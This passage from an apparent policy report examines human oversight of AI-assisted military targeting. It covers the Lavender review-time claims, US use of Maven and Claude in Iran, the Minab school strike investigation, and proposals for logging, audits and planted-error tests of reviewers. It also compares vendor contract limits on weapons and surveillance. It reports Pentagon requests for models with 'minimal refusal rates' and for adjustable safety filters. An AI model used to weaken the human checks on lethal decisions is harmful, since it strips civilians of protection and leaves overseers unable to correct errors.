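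### The claim of 20-second approvals in Gaza

The best-known claim about review times in war comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told them that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military rejected this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

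Neither the officers nor the military produced records of how long reviews took, so outsiders cannot tell whether 20 seconds was typical, exceptional or wrong. Twenty seconds might be enough for a final confirmation after an analyst has spent a day on the file, but it would be very little as the only human check.

Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. They make this point in a footnote to a study of another subject, and say the controversy is beyond its scope. If they are right, part of the responsibility moves from the officer at the screen to whoever chose the threshold. Assuming the scores are accurate, a name with a confidence score of 80 per cent is twice as likely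 to be wrong, before anybody reviews it, as one with 90 per cent.

### What US officials have said about Iran

US officials have described their use of AI against Iran in much more general terms. On 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote him as adding that AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours or even days "into seconds". US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then, according to DefenseScoop (2026). At a later Pentagon briefing, Cooper said that humans "are always in the loop in this process" (New Kerala, 2026).

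Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told Manson that AI helped with the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. He declined to name the tools, but people familiar with the operations told Manson that they included Maven and, within it, Claude. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that his command tests AI tools before deployment and does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions, according to Task & Purpose (2026).

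None of these statements included figures on how long reviewers took, how many recommendations they rejected or how many errors they missed. The most detailed official account is about speed. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and compress targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably describe different parts of the process, and neither includes the time a person spent deciding whether to strike.

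The overall pace of strikes also doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people can review targets at the same time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole campaign. With 21 reviewers on duty at all times, one reviewer could still have spent half an hour on each of the first 1,000 targets, and staff had probably prepared many of those targets before the war began.

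Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and treats Cooper's remark about seconds as apparent confirmation that the military had reached it. But his remark was about how long processes took and gave no number of decisions, so it does not show this. Each decision could also take longer than 3.6 seconds if several people shared the work. If 20 people did, each would have 72 seconds per decision, still less than the 90 seconds the commander had for each entry on the list of 40.

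In a demonstration several years ago, a team of 20 from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. A team that small has far fewer people who might notice that a building is no longer a barracks.

Outside opinion is divided. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls it a misunderstanding that humans have left the loop or that strikes are approved within seconds. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, said in an interview about the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that people tend to accept AI recommendations without corroborating the evidence. Both could be partly right, since a person can take several minutes over a decision and still accept the software's recommendation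 without checking the evidence.

The US military may lack the data to measure how often human reviewers catch errors. In March 2026 a spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is still so, the military cannot compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI, or count how often its reviewers overruled a recommendation. Human decisions also failed to prevent the strike on a school in Minab that killed 175 people. A preliminary inquiry attributed that strike to outdated intelligence, and whether AI played any role is still unresolved, according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*.

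Some of the gains in speed are easier to defend. The Washington Institute reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false warning may send a pilot on an unnecessary detour, but a late one could get the crew killed, so it makes sense to send the warning before anyone has checked it thoroughly.

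### Remedies, and which of them researchers have tested

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Researchers have proposed ways to make approval more effective, but most of the supporting evidence comes from civilian work.

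Giving users independent sources to check has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to think critically about an algorithm's output and verify it themselves. Explanations are less reliable because they can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. For number 12, this suggests showing the officer the original report and its date instead of a longer explanation of the model's reasoning.

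A second reviewer can help too. In the invented example, two reviewers who each catch 70 per cent of errors would together miss 9 per cent, or about one error every two hours, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both look at the same old report, they will probably both approve the clinic as a target. The second reviewer would do better to work from a recent image without seeing the label "barracks".

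Requiring reasons is easy, but an officer in a hurry can copy the model's. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the recommendation, and that the system prompt them at important moments to say what evidence would change their minds. They base these ideas on laboratory work and note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. The aircraft experiments do not show whether recording a view first helps, because every participant did so. Recording a view first is also impractical when the system searches for targets in data that no person could read in time.

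A headquarters could measure the catch rate directly by planting known mistakes in target lists and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security services already do something similar, inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. If the headquarters planted 50 mistakes and reviewers caught 35, it could be fairly confident that the true rate for errors of that kind was between about 56 and 81 per cent. The figure would be a weaker guide to how often reviewers catch real mistakes that are harder to spot than the planted ones. The system would also need a reliable barrier to stop planted targets from reaching a weapon. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring of this kind is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the task. No armed force appears to have published results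 from such a test in targeting.

Limiting the pace of work is the most direct way to give reviewers more time for each recommendation. Limits include minimum review times, breaks and a cap on how many recommendations one person handles in a shift. Supervisors can also watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, which may mean that people have stopped reading. But a minimum review time doesn't ensure that reviewers use it to check the recommendation, and commanders who bought the software for its speed may be reluctant to slow it down.

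A force could reserve the slow reviews for the targets that most need them. Suppose 30 of the 120 hourly recommendations are buildings and 90 are military vehicles in open country. Spending three minutes on each building and 20 seconds on each vehicle would take 120 minutes, so the work would occupy two reviewers instead of six. But the scheme depends on the system sorting targets correctly, and a bus mislabeled as a troop carrier would get the short review. Nobody seems to have tested such a scheme on targeting officers.

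The West Point study provides some indirect support for training, although it did not isolate training's effect. A proper test would randomly assign officers to different courses and then count the planted errors they caught. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers also regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the skill to recognise a bad answer. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes for The Washington Institute that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

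The Pentagon has been expanding access faster than training, at least on its general platform. According to Stanley, GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026, and more than 30,000 people had received training, about one for every 40 users. Many of the others may have learned elsewhere, and most of them probably use it for office work. Stanley's statement does not include a comparable training figure for Maven, which has more than 50,000 users.

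## Review after the fact: records, investigations and what they can still change

If the officer approves number 12 and a missile destroys the clinic, after-the-fact review is the only oversight left. Reviewers can interview witnesses and spend weeks examining a decision that took her 90 seconds. But they need records made at the time, and someone with authority has to act on their findings.

### Which records reviewers need

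To find out how a clinic was mislabelled as a barracks, investigators would start with the model's output, since that is what the officer read. They would also need the prompt, because a request for every building that might have a military use tends to produce more false labels than a request for confirmed barracks. The force should save the source reports as they stood that day, since someone may correct the database after the strike. It should also record the model's version and settings, because a later version might produce the correct label from the same report. Investigators also need to know who approved the strike, how long that person took to decide, and what followed, including any damage assessment or complaint.

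Running the prompt again is a poor substitute for saving the output, because language models usually generate text partly at random, and the same version can give different answers to the same prompt. Asking the model to explain its earlier label doesn't help much either, because the explanation is new text that may have little to do with how the model produced the label.

Connecting the records is usually harder than storing them. At five megabytes per target, the files on 13,000 targets would fit on an ordinary memory card. But the integrator may hold the prompt, while the intelligence report is in one database and the approval in another, and without a shared reference number investigators have to match them by hand. The force also has to keep the recommendations that officers rejected, or nobody can calculate how often they overruled the model. In March the US military said it had no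 way of knowing whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes, which suggests that at least some of these connections were missing.

Several bills would require better records. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in June, would require autonomous weapons and other military AI to keep records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, as far as practicable. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), expressly covers AI that recommends targets. Before deployment, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to determine in writing that the system's logging could support an investigation. This is a stronger safeguard because missing logs would delay deployment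 instead of being discovered after a strike. Neither bill's logging clause mentions prompts or model versions, and it is unclear what a record of a language model's "decision logic" would contain.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation act included a similar duty to keep records and a central repository for failures and near misses, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. As of 17 November, Congress had not finished the act, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

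### Who reviews a strike

US strikes can go through five kinds of review, which differ in purpose and power.

| Review | Main question | What can follow | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage assessment | Did the weapon hit the target, and can the target still function? | A second strike, or a decision that none is necessary | Totals and selected video |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Did the operation probably harm civilians? | Acknowledgement, a condolence payment or a fuller investigation | Sometimes a short finding |
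| Command investigation | What happened, and who or what was at fault? | The commander can change procedures, discipline people or start a criminal case | Nothing by default; sometimes a redacted report |
| Inspector general | Did the Pentagon follow its rules, and do the rules work? | Recommendations, but no orders | Often an unclassified report |
| Congress | Are the policy, the money and the leadership adequate? | Subpoenas, new laws, limits on funds, impeachment | Open hearings, letters and reports |

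Damage assessment is the fastest review, but the analysts who do it take the description of the target as given. When they look at the ruins of number 12, they may well record a destroyed barracks and count the strike as a success. The other reviews begin only after someone questions that description.

A command investigation can go much deeper, since the investigating officer can take sworn statements and examine classified systems. But she reports to the commander who appointed her, and he may have been involved in the events. Outsiders may also learn little of what she finds. One example, which was not about AI, is the Army's investigation into an Iranian drone strike that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait. The Army briefed the families but did not publish the report of nearly 400 pages, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*.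 The Associated Press obtained a copy, but more than 50 of its pages were blank, and the readable parts recommended no discipline, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent casualties, but some of the soldiers' sworn statements in the same report conflict with that conclusion.

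An inspector general is more independent of commanders and can demand documents. The secretary of defense can block an inquiry into certain sensitive operations, but the inspector general must then tell Congress.

### Instruction 3000.17 and the people who carried it out

The Pentagon's main rules on reviewing harm to civilians are in *DOD Instruction 3000.17 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), which took effect on 21 December 2023. The Biden administration began expanding this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, and it issued an action plan a year later. The instruction turned much of that plan into standing policy, according to the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023). It covers both preventing harm and responding to it afterwards.

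When a command receives a report of civilian harm, from its own troops or from outsiders such as journalists, it first checks whether US forces were operating at that place and time. If they were, it assesses whether the operation more likely than not harmed civilians. A positive finding can lead to a public acknowledgement, a condolence payment or an investigation, but it does not mean that anyone broke the law. The instruction implements a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which requires uniform standards for recording strikes and reviewing allegations. A secretary of defense can rewrite the instruction but must still meet that requirement unless Congress repeals it.

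The instruction still seems to exist on paper, as the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* web page listed it in July 2026. But Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carried an investigation by Bloomberg. If one in a hundred of the 13,000 targets in Iran led to an allegation, and each allegation took three working days to assess, the 130 cases would take one person working alone about a year and a half.

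Admiral Cooper told Congress earlier in 2026 that Central Command was focusing on improving its work on civilian harm, and in October the command hosted a symposium on the subject. Kelly's bill would write a civilian-harm office into law, making it harder to abolish, but the bill does not set minimum staffing.

### The investigation of the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. The US military began a full investigation in March. By September, officials were saying it had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon maintained it was still under way. In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits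 Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report does not appear to have come out by early December.

Outsiders can check some of the facts. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the neighbouring military compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

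The investigation's reported findings come from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They said the military's main intelligence database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The demand for more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours left less time to finalise targets, and Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The officials said some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

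No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school before the strike. The officials attributed this to the staff cuts and to a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. Such a review was routine but not required, and it is uncertain whether it would have exposed the error.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, because the software could have worked as the contract specified while its users believed it did more.

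The officials' account goes further than the earlier official statements, which left open whether AI played any role. But *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the account does not establish that AI chose the school. The false label was in the database before Maven processed it, much like the old report behind number 12. If the officials are right, the AI contributed mainly because people trusted it to do a check it did not do. Good logs would help test that claim. If analysts opened a recent image and misread it, they may need better training, but if nobody opened one, the force could require analysts to do so before approval.

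A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That standard is lower than the one for proof in a criminal trial, and the report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

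The strike has already led Palantir to add a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had caught some anomalies. Without figures for missed errors and false alarms, it is hard to tell how much safer this makes the process. The function could also strengthen the belief that Maven will catch whatever people overlook.

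### What Congress can find out

Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 6 July about the Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies for classified networks. She asked for the full contracts and any safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of target selection, which tools it uses and how it validates their output. She objected that the Pentagon's announcement had measured success by the number of users and prompts. She did not ask which records the Pentagon keeps, although its answers on accuracy would depend on them.

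Warren requested answers by 20 July, but the Pentagon does not have to reply to a letter from a single senator. A committee can issue a subpoena, but that usually requires the support of the majority party, which limited what Democrats seeking the Minab findings could do in 2026. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth in October.

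The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report on the strike within 30 days of completing it. Since the Pentagon largely decides when an investigation is complete, it could delay the deadline by keeping the investigation open. This provision also wouldn't require the Pentagon to publish the report.

In principle, Congress can also punish officials. A resolution to impeach Hegseth cited the reported cuts to the civilian-harm office, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send it to committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Democrats take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026),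 and can then issue subpoenas themselves.

### How many errors an audit finds

Investigations usually begin with a known disaster. An audit can find errors that nobody has reported, but a small audit often misses them. Suppose a headquarters makes 300 AI-assisted decisions a day and 2 per cent, or six, are wrong. At the end of each week, auditors examine 50 decisions chosen at random. The chance that they find no errors is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. They would need to examine 149 decisions to reduce it to 5 per cent.

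These figures assume that auditors recognise every error they examine. If they recognise only 70 per cent, perhaps because they consult the same outdated database as the officers, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 50 falls to about 51 per cent. A clean audit is also weak evidence that a system is safe. Even if 5 per cent of decisions were wrong, about one audit in 13 would find no errors.

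Meanwhile the errors continue at the old rate. On average, auditors would find the first one after about 1.6 weekly audits. By then the headquarters would have made about 66 wrong decisions. If it then needed three weeks to find the cause and change the system, it would make another 126, for a total of about 192. Auditing 50 decisions every day instead of every week would avoid about 57 of these. Cutting the repair time from three weeks to one would avoid 84, so a faster response can prevent more errors than seven times as much auditing. The headquarters could avoid even more by suspending the tool as soon as auditors found an error, but only if it could work without the tool.

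Auditors can also look where errors are more likely. Suppose a quarter of decisions rest on old reports, and 6 per cent of those decisions are wrong, making up three-quarters of all errors. A sample of 50 from that group would include at least one error about 95 per cent of the time. To choose such a sample, the auditors need a record of each report's date.

### Whether review can replace a check beforehand

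After-the-fact review has advantages for a force that makes many quick decisions. It does not delay strikes, and in the example the auditors examine only 50 of 2,100 decisions a week. They can also find patterns that no officer would see from a single target.

The main objection to review after the fact is that it cannot reverse a death. The headquarters could correct the 192 wrong decisions if they were mistakes in sorting maintenance reports, but if each one killed a family, even an audit that worked as planned would find the problem only after those families were dead. This is a strong argument against relying on review alone for lethal strikes, but not against doing the review, since without it the same error would kill more people.

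The benefits of learning can also be temporary. The Kabul strike led to a plan, an instruction and specialist teams, but Hegseth had dismantled most of those teams before the Minab strike. A lesson also protects people only if it reaches those who choose the targets, and the analyst's 2019 warning apparently never reached them.

Deterrence depends on officers expecting that someone will discover a careless approval and hold them responsible. An investigation whose results are still secret nine months after the strike probably does little to convince the public that this will happen, though officers may know more than outsiders about its consequences. But people who fear harsh punishment may hide near misses. Kelly's bill would model its incident repository on aviation safety reporting, which encourages pilots to report mistakes by limiting the penalties. A force could protect honest reports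 of error while punishing concealment and recklessness.

Responsibility may be hard to assign even when the facts are known. In Small Wars Journal (2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, described a concern about civilian casualties "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Minab seems to present the opposite problem, because many people made decisions that contributed to the strike. Someone left the database uncorrected, others shortened the planning or cut the specialist staff, and others trusted the software. Each could argue that someone else should have caught the error.

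Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to identify an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them, for each high-consequence use of AI. Naming one person in advance would make it easier to assign blame, but it could also make a scapegoat of someone who had 90 seconds to decide and no access to the sources. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring that the decision-maker have training, relevant information and the practical ability to stop the system. Investigators could then ask whether superiors had provided these and whether the decision-maker had used them.

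The table compares the three timings, with separate rows for the two forms of human decision during use.

| Timing | What it can prevent | What it needs | How it fails | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use: prior approval | Forbidden kinds of use and defects that tests reveal | Realistic tests, a defined use, a new review when either the model or the use changes | Good average accuracy hides individual errors; staff put the tool to new uses | Choosing which tools to field, and setting limits for situations too fast for case-by-case approval |
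| During use: human in the loop | A particular wrong strike | Time, independent information, authority to refuse | The reviewer accepts a false label or approves out of habit | Planned strikes, especially on buildings, where delay is affordable |
| During use: human on the loop | An engagement that is visibly going wrong | A clear warning, a working link, enough seconds to abort | Inaction or a lost link lets the strike proceed | Defence against missiles and drones, where delay may cost lives |
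| After use: review | Repetition of an error | Complete records, independent reviewers, authority to change the system | It comes too late for the first victims; nobody acts on the findings | Frequent decisions that someone can reverse; for lethal strikes, only in addition to earlier checks |

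## Which uses the vendor contracts rule out

A vendor can first limit military use of its model in the contract. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI started with similar July 2025 contracts, worth up to $200 million each, to build prototype AI tools for the Pentagon. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

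The government blacked out much of the text, and the passages The Intercept describes deal mostly with cooperation. The companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats. They agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, hold exercises with its staff and forecast the risks of their own future models. All four agreements mention refining models for areas that include "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents cast some doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. The phrase "autonomous systems" alone is weak evidence, since it could refer to an unarmed survey drone or a program that files supply orders by itself.

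### The order to buy AI for "any lawful use"

In talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept an "all lawful purposes" clause. The demand also covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Hegseth extended the demand beyond Anthropic on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

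Defense One (2026) read the order as holding AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force. For the two uses that worried Anthropic, the law forbids less than one might expect. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, which drew on advice from an expert in national security law, says that, to its knowledge, only Pentagon policy, in particular Directive 3000.09, specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The general law on armed force still applies, so a deliberate attack on civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine chose the target.

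Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US authorities can legally buy information from data brokers. He said that if they buy enough of it and analyse it with AI, they may in effect be conducting mass surveillance of Americans.

### The terms side by side

Public information about the vendors' terms comes from sources of very different quality. The California court described Anthropic's restrictions. OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and The Intercept obtained a redacted version. Google's wording comes from a report by the news site The Information, which cited one unnamed person. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quote that report.

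| Terms | Weapons | Surveillance | How the wording is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy for military work | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance of Americans | Court findings; the full policy does not appear to be public |
| OpenAI, 27 February 2026, with an addition of 2 March | No independent direction of autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Excerpts published by OpenAI; redacted contract released under the Freedom of Information Act |
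| Google, 27 April 2026 | "Not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control | The same wording, for domestic mass surveillance | One unnamed source |
| xAI's classified contract | Unknown | Unknown | Only papers from its 2025 deal released, with redactions |

### Anthropic's two bans and the talks about them

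Anthropic's policy for military work was already looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Between 4 December and 4 March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language about the remaining limits.

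Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A better model could resolve the objection about weapons, but it would not close the gap in surveillance law.

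On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Amodei refused publicly the day before the deadline. But Michael kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk, he sent new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

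*A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports some of the disputed wording. In one clause, which the post attributes to Michael, the Pentagon would promise appropriate human oversight and would "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", with the words "as appropriate" at the end. Anthropic's lawyers saw those two words as a loophole. The words could have a legitimate purpose, because an enemy might learn to exploit an override. But the Pentagon would have promised very little if it could decide that no override was appropriate.

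According to thezvi, surveillance was probably the last obstacle. Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law on spying for foreign intelligence, as long as Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on that analysis. This account rests partly on private sources, and thezvi openly sides with Anthropic.

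Michael has since described the dispute more broadly, saying in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That doesn't match the court's finding that Anthropic had agreed to drop most restrictions and held out over two uses. He may have meant the company's commercial terms, or its position before it made concessions.

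### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI began negotiating on a Wednesday and signed two days later, on Friday, 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". The company announced three red lines: its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. The published contract language is narrower. It allows all lawful purposes, and it forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons only where some other rule already requires human control.

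The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness, because it barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and so left room for monitoring under whatever constraints the Pentagon considered sufficient. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition under which the Pentagon "understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through personal data that the Pentagon buys. OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement.

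Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thought the addition was an improvement if both sides carry it out in good faith, because current law lets agencies analyse purchased data on Americans. In a post that thezvi reproduces, he then looked for loopholes by arguing as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer. Such a lawyer could argue that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in FISA, which the contract cites, and covers only intercepting communications, not searching purchased location records. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, so those words might not cover a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and booked a trip to New York. Carson said that "maybe" someone would really read the clause this way.

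If the addition works as OpenAI describes, it is odd that the Pentagon agreed to it. The addition would forbid something lawful, which Hegseth's memorandum was meant to prevent. It would also give OpenAI much the same protection that, according to thezvi, the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or thezvi's sources were wrong about the final offer. Pentagon lawyers may also read the new words much as Carson's imaginary colleague does.

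The rest of the contract could settle some of this, but the government redacted all of a section headed "System Oversight". OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines. Even the released documents need some caution. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a government lawyer confirmed one version as final, then disowned it. That version asked for models with "minimal refusal rates", language OpenAI says it had rejected.

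### Google's terms

Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a person who said Google signed on 27 April. It also reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the deal and that Google said it had amended its existing contract. Neither the official nor Google appears to have confirmed the wording published by The Information. According to The Information, the agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", adds the sentence on surveillance and weapons, and states that it "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

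Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, considers Google's sentence on surveillance and weapons not legally binding. On his reading, "is not intended for, and should not be used for" means that Google would dislike such a use, but the use would not breach the contract. OpenAI's wording supports his reading, since its clauses use "will not" and "shall not", the usual language of obligation. An unpublished part of Google's agreement could still make the sentence binding.

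Amos Toh of the Brennan Center at New York University said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily mean that a person stands between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The sentence is also grammatically ambiguous, because the words "without appropriate human oversight and control" come at the end and seem to apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, supervised mass surveillance would be acceptable.

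Google replied publicly that it remains committed to a consensus that AI should not serve domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The reply repeats the disputed phrase and does not address Bullock's point. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

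### Protests and resignations at Google

On the day of the signing, more than 600 Google employees sent a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. On this view, a stricter clause would have helped little, because Google could not have known whether anyone was breaking it.

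Google employees had won a similar dispute in 2018. After thousands protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped that promise in 2025. The 2026 letter came from about 600 of nearly 195,000 employees, or 0.3 per cent, according to figures that Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* took from Business Insider. It did not stop the deal, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the episode had raised the question of whether employees have any real power over how their work is used. The letter may have failed partly because fewer employees protested. The Pentagon had also just shown what could happen to a company that refused, and Google's competitors had already signed.

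Several people left Google. Turner resigned in June, and in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* he says he fought the agreement while he worked there. He had proposed a framework for military AI that would have kept AI targeting under human control. Google told Business Insider it had been receptive to his ideas, but Turner writes that nobody evaluated the framework. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also left over the contracts in June.

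Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, took sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she also objected to Google's contract with Israel. She objected to helping armed forces kill people, so different wording in the deal would probably not have kept her at Google.

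### xAI and the agreements of 1 May

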